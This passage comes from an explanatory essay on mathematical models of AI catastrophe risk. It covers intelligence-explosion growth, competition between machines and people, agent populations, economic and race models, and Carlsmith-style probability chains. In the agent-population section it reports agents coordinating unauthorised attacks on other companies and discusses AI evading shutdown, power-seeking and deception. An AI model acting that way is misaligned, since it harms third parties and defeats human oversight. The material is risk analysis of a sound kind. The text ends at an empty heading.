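Growth becomes infinite again only if the generation time shrinks towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord cites an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this continued, they would complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

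Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum generation time. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds but affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable. Designing a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then settle into a fast exponential, and eventually level off at some limit.

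This makes infinite growth less likely, but growth can still be fast. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take just under four years and the next twelve take one more year. After five years, the computers are more than 100,000 times as fast as at the start. Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

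### The AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to put dates on this process is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers until it becomes superintelligent or progress stalls.

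The fastest outcomes usually need what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last purely because the AI chooses better experiments. This depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is another form of the question of whether *φ* exceeds 1. Better programming matters less and less at this stage because the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

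The group says that only some of the inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. With co-author Eli Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance of going from automated programming to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

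Changes to the equations have moved the forecasts at least as much as new evidence has. The December version put fully automated programming about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, mostly because it represented AI's help with research differently. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then added Ord's generation time (the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new discovery), which made the later stages somewhat slower.

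The same update includes a model simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that programming is fully automated when they are 20 times as fast. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, full automation takes 33 months. If they are four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported on average in an April survey, it takes 13 months. Estimates of the current speedup, the model's most important input, differ by more than a factor of three.

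METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an alternative to the AI Futures Model that has 8 parameters instead of 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date by which AI will do over 99% of AI research. The model reaches very capable systems without assuming that AI ever fully automates programming or acquires superhuman research taste. A forecast of rapid AI progress therefore depends less on those two assumptions, but the model still extrapolates current trends in computing power and algorithms.

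### Present evidence on the exponent

Modellers can't estimate *φ* from a graph of AI progress alone, because the number of researchers and the supply of computing power have also been growing. To isolate the feedback, they have to compare progress with the effort that went into it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of progress over time. One is efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it already handles. The other is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Older models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year students could do better research than one outstanding scientist. Tadepalli separates them and shows that, with computing power and human staff held fixed, growth accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. If AI can't take on new tasks, the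 people doing the remaining ones limit growth. If efficiency doesn't improve, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

He measures each with a returns figure. For efficiency, it is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation above, *φ* ends up above 1 only if the lower of the two figures is above 1. His estimate for efficiency is

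0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07,

the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale. Doubling research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when it needs to be twice as efficient to keep up. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The figure for taking on new tasks is higher, at 3.45, but its interval also includes values below 1.

When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, growth accelerates indefinitely in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The share is zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates indefinitely, so measuring it better would help more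 than refining the equations. Better measurements still might not settle the matter, since Ord shows that the returns over any limited stretch can't prove or rule out a later explosion.

Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments. That need could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking. Researchers with good research taste choose experiments well, so they need fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran all the experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half as much computing power as each task's best expert to reach the same score.

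That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A three-month doubling time means a 16-fold improvement over a year, but the 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months gives a range from fivefold to more than a hundredfold. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

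Those results depend on which measurement one extrapolates. The models' final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing power they used, have doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose tasks with quick, checkable results, which much research lacks. The models look weaker on less tidy problems. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments based on recent papers. Their first choices were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever experiment a model had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work that human researchers in the same fields went on to do, and finds that the AI falls well short, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

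Reports from Google DeepMind seem to conflict on how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's account of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

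Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company needs ever more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may now supply much of that effort. In the equation, that would mean *φ* is below 1 and growing inputs make up the difference. A steady line is therefore evidence against an explosion already under way, but not against AI doing a large share of the work. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show that *φ* exceeds 1, since even very large contributions can have diminishing returns.

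### Competition for shared resources

None of these growth equations includes people. To add them, a modeller can borrow from ecology, where the Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe two populations living off the same resources. Let *H* be the number of people and *M* the number of machines:

d*H*/d*t* = *r*₁*H*[1 − (*H* + *aM*)/*K*₁]

d*M*/d*t* = *r*₂*M*[1 − (*M* + *bH*)/*K*₂].

*K*₁ is the number of people the world could support without machines, and *K*₂ is the number of machines it could support without people. Each machine uses resources that would have supported *a* people, and each person uses resources that would have supported *b* machines. The two *r*s are the growth rates when resources are plentiful.

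To find out when machines drive people out, suppose they have already filled the world, so that *M* = *K*₂, and ask whether a small group of people could grow. Their growth rate is *r*₁(1 − *aK*₂/*K*₁), which is negative if *aK*₂ > *K*₁. Then suppose people have filled the world and a few machines arrive. The machines can grow if *bK*₁ < *K*₂. If both conditions hold,

*aK*₂ > *K*₁ and *bK*₁ < *K*₂,

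machines exclude people whatever the starting numbers. If neither holds, people exclude machines. If only *aK*₂ > *K*₁ holds, whoever is well established first keeps the other out, so people could prevent the takeover by acting while machines were few. If only *bK*₁ < *K*₂ holds, the two coexist.

Suppose the world could support 10 billion people or 50 billion machines, and people take nothing that machines need, so *b* is zero. The human population then settles at 10 billion minus 50 billion times *a*. That leaves 5 billion people if *a* is 0.1, 500 million if it is 0.19, and none if it is 0.2 or more. As with *φ*, a small change in *a* near the threshold determines whether people survive.

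Exclusion can also be very slow. With 50 billion machines in place from the start, an *a* of 0.3 and an *r*₁ of 3% a year, a human population of 8.3 billion takes about 1,460 years to fall below one person. If *a* is 3, it takes 54 years. Reporting only that machines exclude people therefore omits whether this takes decades or more than a thousand years.

The equations also don't let the machines choose how to act. If people are useful to the machines, *b* is negative, but the condition for exclusion stays the same. The machines still use up what people need, even though there would be more machines if people survived. An AI that could plan, like the one in Thompson's taxation game, might leave people enough to live on. The model also uses one value of *a* for the whole world, so it leaves out remote places where machines have little use for the land.

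*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses what they could mean for policy. Alvin Moon, who worked on RAND's study of extinction scenarios, is a co-author. An indicator can be useful without a forecast, as R0, the average number of people each infected person infects, is early in an outbreak. But researchers can estimate R0 from real infections, and nobody has yet observed a population of machines competing with people for the resources people need to survive.

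### When AI systems behave like a population

The equations apply only if existing AI systems bring about new ones that can do the same, and do so faster than systems are lost. Machines that people build and switch off at will are not a population in the ecological sense, however many there are, because their number depends on what people order, as with cars.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, turn this into a growth model. They count an AI system as a member of the population only if it is running and can help to add further members, so a copied file doesn't count. Suppose *N* members make a joint attempt to expand, with a chance *p*(*N*) of success. If it succeeds, they add an average of *κ* new members for each existing one. Meanwhile, a fraction *μ* of members run out of money or computing power, or people find them and shut them down. If *τ* is the length of one attempt,

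*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*].

The population grows if *κp*(*N*)/*μ* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, so this ratio is analogous to R0. If members act alone, the chance of success doesn't depend on *N*, so neither does the threshold. If they work together and a larger group is more likely to succeed, there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows.

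Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.1, so the chance of success has to exceed 20%. Suppose also that this chance is 10% for a group of 100, and that the chance of failure falls by about 7% each time the group doubles. The critical size is then about 325. If defenders find and shut down members 50% faster, raising *μ* to 0.15, the critical size rises to about 1,230. These numbers are invented, but the form of Crawley and Tanaka's equation implies that a safety test on a few dozen agents can't show that a few thousand would be safe, even if the individual agents are identical. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually under controlled conditions and measuring how the group's abilities grow.

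Agents have already met one of the conditions, collaboration. Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a shared message board and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other companies' systems. The incident does not show a population that sustains itself. The model also assumes that computing power never runs short and that larger groups are no easier to detect. A shortage of computing power or easier detection would slow the growth. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion, not a source of precise predictions. It includes people only through the rate at which they shut agents down, so it can describe a population of agents escaping human control but not what happens to the humans.

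### Economic models that start from a hazard rate

Economists have assumed a hazard rate for extinction, without modeling what causes it, and asked how much of that risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford University models the trade-off between economic growth from AI and the risk of extinction. In his basic example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk per year of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years to use it before stopping for good. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption and starts at 6. Each year of AI then adds 0.1 to well-being but carries an expected loss of 1% of it. The gain exceeds the expected loss until well-being reaches 10, which takes 40 years. Over that time, there is a 33% chance that AI kills everyone, and if it does not, people become 55 times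 as rich.

If extra consumption loses its value faster, as it does in a common alternative formula for well-being, Jones's society stops using AI after only four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. The exercise shows that policymakers' tolerance for risk should depend on how much their society still gains from getting richer. It can't establish whether the hazard is 1% a year, because Jones chose that number.

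In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell let the hazard depend on technology and on safety spending. They find that faster progress can reduce the total risk, partly because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is about 10%. But faster progress through the same inventions doesn't help if the danger comes from each new invention rather than from the years spent living with it. The policy conclusion therefore depends on what the equations assume about how the hazard arises. For a misaligned superintelligence, the risk may come more from building it than from the years before.

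In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare possible futures, from extinction to abundance. They conclude that even a small probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not building the technology. These conclusions follow from the value they place on survival and the probabilities they assign. As in the other two models, someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone can set the hazard to zero without contradicting the equations.

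### A race between two states

The economic models treat society as one decision-maker, but a country may fear that if it stops developing AI, a rival will continue. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states by an amount *C*.

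With *W* at 1 and uncertainty about who would win at the lower of the levels the paper illustrates, two equally capable states both race if *C* is below about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would do what it expected the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

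Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, contrary to the common claim that rivals have no choice but to race. This is a useful answer to anyone who says a moratorium is impossible in principle, but it is unclear whether the model describes a moratorium. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win, with no risk of catastrophe, so the choice is between fast, risky development and slower, perfectly safe development, which nobody knows how to do.

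The 15% is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which experts gave probabilities for outcomes that include permanent loss of control as well as extinction. In the model, a state gains more speed the more risk it takes, so a more dangerous technology makes pausing alone harder to justify. Raising the 15% to 30% increases the cost of catastrophe (*C*) at which a state would pause regardless of its rival from 8.9 to about 21. The equations would be the same if *C* were the cost of a nuclear accident that racing made more likely.

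The winner's advantage is also fixed in advance, although it should depend on how AI improves. In the growth equation at the start of this section, if *φ* is 1, a state that is one unit of time ahead always has 1.65 times its rival's capability. If *φ* is 1.2, the same lead gives it 2.5 times its rival's capability at time 5 and 32 times at time 9. States that expect explosive growth therefore have more reason to fear coming second, but whether they should expect it depends on whether *φ* is above 1, which current data can't establish.

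## Putting a probability and an error range on the whole chain

Researchers can't yet say whether *φ* is above 1, what goals a future AI will have, or whether people would discover a dangerous project in time. Calculating a single probability of extinction requires assigning probabilities to the possible answers and combining them. The arithmetic is simple, but the assumptions behind that calculation can change the result more than the individual probabilities do.

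### Combining stages and routes

Suppose one route to extinction has three stages: people build a dangerous AI, it takes control, and everyone dies. The probability of the whole route is

P(built) × P(control, if built) × P(everyone dies, if it has control).

Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% gives 1%. Each later probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Someone who gives an AI a 10% chance of taking control, all things considered, has already allowed for the chance that nobody builds it. Multiplying that 10% by a 50% chance that the AI is built would count that uncertainty twice.

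If there are several routes, any one of them is enough. When the routes are independent,

P(any route) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Routes with chances of 5%, 3% and 1% give 8.8% in total, slightly less than their sum because more than one could happen.

Routes to extinction are rarely independent, though, since most of them need the same kind of AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI arises that can take over and wants everyone dead. It could try five methods, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97%, so the total risk is 9.7%. Each method alone has a 5% chance of killing everyone (10% × 50%), so a modeller who treated them as five separate risks would get 23%.

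Engineers draw such calculations as trees. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, an event tree starts from an incident, such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes, with an AND gate where all the causes are needed and an OR gate where any one is enough.

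### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation for AI follows a single route. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a probability for each of six premises that must all come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
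| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

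In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill anyone. To estimate the probability of extinction, a modeller would have to replace the 95% with the chance that disempowered people all die, which depends on what the AI gains by keeping them alive and how it could reach the last survivors. The estimate would be 0.5% if that chance is 10%, and 4.9% if it is 90%.

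Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, and when he entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also worried that he discussed the subject mostly with people who were already concerned about it, and that the argument describes "a very specific way things could go". But a catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

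### Fault trees and software

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had already drawn a fault tree with six conditions joined by AND:

- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that is able to start that process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
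- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Below these, OR gates add alternatives. For example, the first self-improving AI might have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought doing so rigorously would take a lot more research. They also assumed, for their model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave nearly the opposite assumption a 95% probability, so putting his numbers into their tree would mix two different outcomes.

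Barrett and Baum's most useful idea is a gate marked "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that people could build into an AI before it starts improving itself: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. The gate has a question mark because nobody knows whether one working measure would be enough or all four are necessary. Suppose each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability that safety fails is about 6% if one working measure is enough, since all four would have to fail, and about 94% if all four are necessary. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result both ways, perhaps with a probability for each version of the gate. The calculation then includes some of the uncertainty about the model's structure, but only for alternatives that somebody has thought of.

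Carlsmith's reviewers, whose estimates gave the MTAIR software model its median of 9.15%, disagreed widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a distribution to their answers, with about a tenth of expert opinion above 17% and a twentieth above 27%. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the division into six premises, so the median and spread leave out the people who may have disagreed with that structure most.

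Users of the software can combine the chain's estimate with broader arguments, such as comparisons with earlier technologies. They decide how much weight each deserves, since no data determine the weights. For example, if the chain gives 9%, a comparison gives 1%, and the chain counts three times as much, the weighted average is 7%.

### Bates and the low-risk world

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued that people who multiply their best guesses overlook how uncertain those guesses are. His essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, won a third prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

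He borrowed his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that multiplying plausible estimates suggests many alien civilisations, yet we see none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replied that, because the estimates are so uncertain, the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a high chance of there being none. Bates quotes Alexander's example, in which God flips a coin and makes either ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

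Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed somebody invents human-level AI and dropped the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then created 5,000 artificial forecasters, taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent, so that one forecaster might combine the views of six people. About half of these forecasters gave an overall probability below 3%, and around 5% of them gave 50% or more. His best estimate, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of their results. The geometric mean of *n* values is the *n*th root of their product, and low values reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average. The geometric mean of 1% and 100% is 10%, whereas the ordinary average is about 50%.

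The results cluster at the low end because the answers are multiplied, so a high one can't make up for a low one. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a stage at 100% doesn't raise it. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the average is misleading because it describes neither the many safe worlds nor the few very dangerous ones. He would therefore spend more on finding out which kind we live in. The question that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. Respondents' average estimate of the chance of failure was 57%, and the average among those who called themselves experts was 76%.

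### Objections to the 1.6%

The coin-flip argument doesn't carry over from aliens to AI. The alien puzzle is about the chance that the number of civilisations is zero, whereas each simulated result in the AI calculation is already a probability. If a coin decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is the ordinary average, 18%. In Bates's results, the 5% of forecasters who put the risk at 50% or more contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the risk, which is more than his total of 1.6%. The ordinary average of all his forecasters' estimates is about 9.7%.

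In his defence, he compared the problem to buying a house in a street where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. Suppose one house in five has the bad wiring and a 40% chance of burning down within ten years, while the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who can't tell them apart faces a risk of 8.8%. The geometric mean of the houses' risks is about 2%, and an insurer who set premiums by that figure would go bankrupt. But the buyer should still pay someone to inspect the wiring, and Bates's case for more research is sound for the same reason.

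His simulated forecasters correspond less clearly to possible worlds than the houses do. One respondent might say 50% because they think the outcome really is a toss-up, and another because they think making AI safe will turn out to be either easy or nearly impossible. Only the second believes that research could show that we live in a safe world, but the survey records the same number for both. The spread in the simulation comes from differences between respondents, so it measures how much they disagree and only indirectly what anyone could find out.

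The estimate also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When he removed them at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Bates himself pointed out a more basic weakness, which is that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the stages are correlated. It draws each answer from a different person, so it loses any tendency of one person to be optimistic or pessimistic at every stage. When he kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.7% to about 17%.

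### Same inputs, different answers

The estimate for the whole chain can depend heavily on whether the stprobabilities of its stages are correlated. Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages, and each stage's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. In one version, the six probabilities are independent, as if somebody flipped a separate coin for each. In the other, one coin flip sets them all, so they are either all 0.1 or all 0.9.

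| | Six separate coins | One coin for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1.6% | 27% |
| Typical result | Median of 0.07% | Half the time 53%, half the time one in a million |
| Geometric mean | 0.07% | 0.07% |

With separate coins, each stage averages 0.5, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. With one coin, the average is half of 0.9^6 plus half of 0.1^6, or about 27%. Each stage has exactly the same range in both versions, yet the answers are 17 times apart, and the whole difference comes from a structural assumption. The geometric mean doesn't change at all, which is another reason not to use it as an estimate of risk. (Taking it on odds, as Bates did, gives 0.07% and 0.11%.)

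Stages can also offset one another. If three of them are always at 0.9 and the other three at 0.1, but nobody knows which are which, the risk is always 0.07%. Each stage is still equally likely to be high or low, but the possible answers now differ by a factor of more than 350, depending on how the stages are related.

Some links between the real stages probably make them more likely to occur together, and others less likely. An AI that is unexpectedly good at deception would make several stages more likely at once, because it would make safety look easier to achieve than it is, be more likely to pass the tests before deployment, and be harder to stop afterwards. Early accidents could make later stages less likely, because visible damage from one system may frighten people into controlling the next. Carlsmith expected a good number of such warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. A modeller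 who gave equal weight to the separate coins and the single coin would get 14%, but justifying those weights would take evidence about the causes that the stages share, which no survey of opinions about individual stages can provide.

Conditional probabilities account for these links if the forecaster updates after each stage. In the single-coin version, the first stage has a 50% chance. If it happens, the coin probably landed on 0.9, so the second stage now has an 82% chance. The remaining four have chances of about 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and multiplying all six gives 27%. A forecaster who answers 50% every time, because each stage considered alone has a 50% chance, gets 1.6%.

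### Too many stages, or too many routes

Failing to update is part of a broader criticism of probability chains, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith takes the criticism seriously and lists three versions of it. First, people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. Second, they are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. Third, the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

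This reluctance alone can make the combined probability much too low. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can give six stages a combined probability of at most 53%, and twenty stages at most 12%, even if every stage is nearly certain. A sceptic could therefore make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

Carlsmith checked his estimate by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product was 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent. He also fairly pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do require many conditions, and leaving some out of the argument doesn't make the event more likely.

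A long list of routes to disaster can be criticized for the opposite reason, that it makes disaster look too likely. The bias is the same reluctance to use probabilities near 0% or 100%. If people therefore give every conceivable route a 1% chance, ten independent routes produce a total risk of almost 10%, and a hundred produce 63%.

The two charges are closely related, because a chain of stages leading to disaster is also a list of ways to escape it. Carlsmith rewrote his premises as such a list: a 35% chance that people can't build such systems by 2070, then a 20% chance that they have no strong incentive to, and so on. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of these holds, and the result is the same 95% chance of safety. Similarly, a list of routes to disaster is also a chain, because people survive only if they avoid every route. Anyone who distrusts long chains in general should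 doubt the pessimist's list of routes as much as the optimist's list of stages.

A better check is to divide a stage and see whether its probability stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a stage 60%, then splits it into two parts and gives each 70%. The parts multiply to 49%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The check can detect the bias without anyone knowing the true risk, though it doesn't show which number is wrong.

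### Starting from similar cases instead

Forecasters can avoid chains by asking how often similar events have ended badly. Freitas-Groff collected many sets of similar events, known as reference classes, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The table gives his figures for extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | What stands in for human extinction | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
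| A newly intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| People invent something threatening | Extinction caused by the invention | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| A company sells a new product | A serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | An incident that kills eight billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

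For inventions, he has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. His formula, which resembles Laplace's rule, gives 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* cases without an extinction. The result is 0.6% if one counts 81 individual past inventions, but 6% if one counts seven broad categories of them.

Taking the classes together, Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4% depending on the method. He also estimates the share of humans' current resources that AI would control, with a range of 5% to 60% and averages of about 16% to 26%. He bases this estimate on measures such as the share of land that people use and the share of assets that governments and companies own. An expected share of 20% might mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything or that it has a one-in-five chance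 of controlling it all. Only the second case comes close to the takeover that Carlsmith had in mind.

Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between his ranges for extinction and for control. Carlsmith's 5% is just above the averages for extinction and well below those for control, so the two methods roughly agree. The agreement is not very impressive, because the top of the extinction range is more than 1,600 times the bottom.

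Critics call this kind of argument reference-class tennis, because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. The earlier comparisons with past inventions and past human species, which gave 1% and 93%, are an example. Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to get a high or low number. In his data, the more someone relies on what humans have done to other animals, the more worried they should be.

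### Turning a decade into a year

People also give their estimates for different periods, which makes them hard to compare. Hubinger's figure is over 10% within a decade, while Carlsmith's runs to 2070. To convert a probability into a constant yearly hazard *h*, solve

(1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9,

which gives about 1.05% a year for a 10% chance per decade. This is close to the 1% that Jones assumed in his model of growth and extinction. If it continued from 2026 to 2070, the total would be 37%. Carlsmith's original 5% over 49 years works out at about 0.1% a year, a tenth of Hubinger's rate, although Carlsmith's figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

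A constant hazard is convenient but probably wrong for superintelligence, since most of the danger may come around the time people build it. An estimate therefore needs to show how the risk is distributed over time, as well as the total. Suppose the risk over a decade is 10%. If it is spread evenly, people who survive the first five years face a risk of about 5% in the remaining five. If it all falls in the eighth year, they still face the full 10%, and the five quiet years are no evidence that the forecast was too high.

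### What belongs in the error range

Some researchers ask developers to calculate and publish, before they build an advanced system, the probability that they will lose control of it. The figure would need a date, a precisely defined outcome, and an error range that covers more than uncertainty about the inputs.

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is for existential catastrophe, so a range for extinction also needs the chance that everyone dies after a takeover. If that chance is anywhere from 10% to 90%, the range for extinction runs from about 0.1% to 36%. This still assumes that his six premises are the right ones and leaves out every other route to extinction.

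The range should also include the results of different assumptions about dependence, which mattered far more than any single input in the six-stage example. If nobody knows whether one safeguard is enough, the range should include results from both versions of the gate. Modelers should also state who supplied the probabilities. Bates found that self-described experts were more worried than other respondents, and suspected that people who find AI alarming are more likely to put in the time to become experts. Asking more people from the same group would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct any such bias.

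Then there is the chance that the whole model is wrong in a way nobody has listed. If *w* is the probability of that, and *r* is the risk one would assign without the model, then

total risk = (1 − *w*) × model's result + *w* × *r*.

Suppose a model gives 0.1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the estimate from reference classes is 5%. The total is 0.59%, and most of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The same calculation lowers very high estimates. If a model gives 95% but has a three-in-ten chance of being badly wrong, the total with the same 5% is 68%. Very low and very high estimates therefore both require a lot of confidence in the model's structure, which is seldom justified when the argument has six untested stages.

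Reporting only one wide range would hide the most useful information. In the six-stage example, the entire width of the range, from 0.07% to 27%, comes from a single assumption about dependence between the stages. A table with a separate row for each assumption shows this, and a reader who rejects an assumption can cross out its row and keep the rest.

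## How to test a model of an event that has never happened

A reader needs some way to check the assumption behind a row of such a table before crossing it out. Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and survival is weak evidence against one. Suppose someone thinks two models are equally likely to be right, one giving a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and the other giving zero. If the decade passes without extinction, the probability they give the first model should fall only from 50% to 47%.

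The remaining checks are indirect. Researchers can measure a model's inputs, watch for smaller events that should come before extinction, and study cases in which one species eliminated others. If a model relies on people's judgement, researchers can check how well those people have forecast other things.

### Inputs that people can measure now

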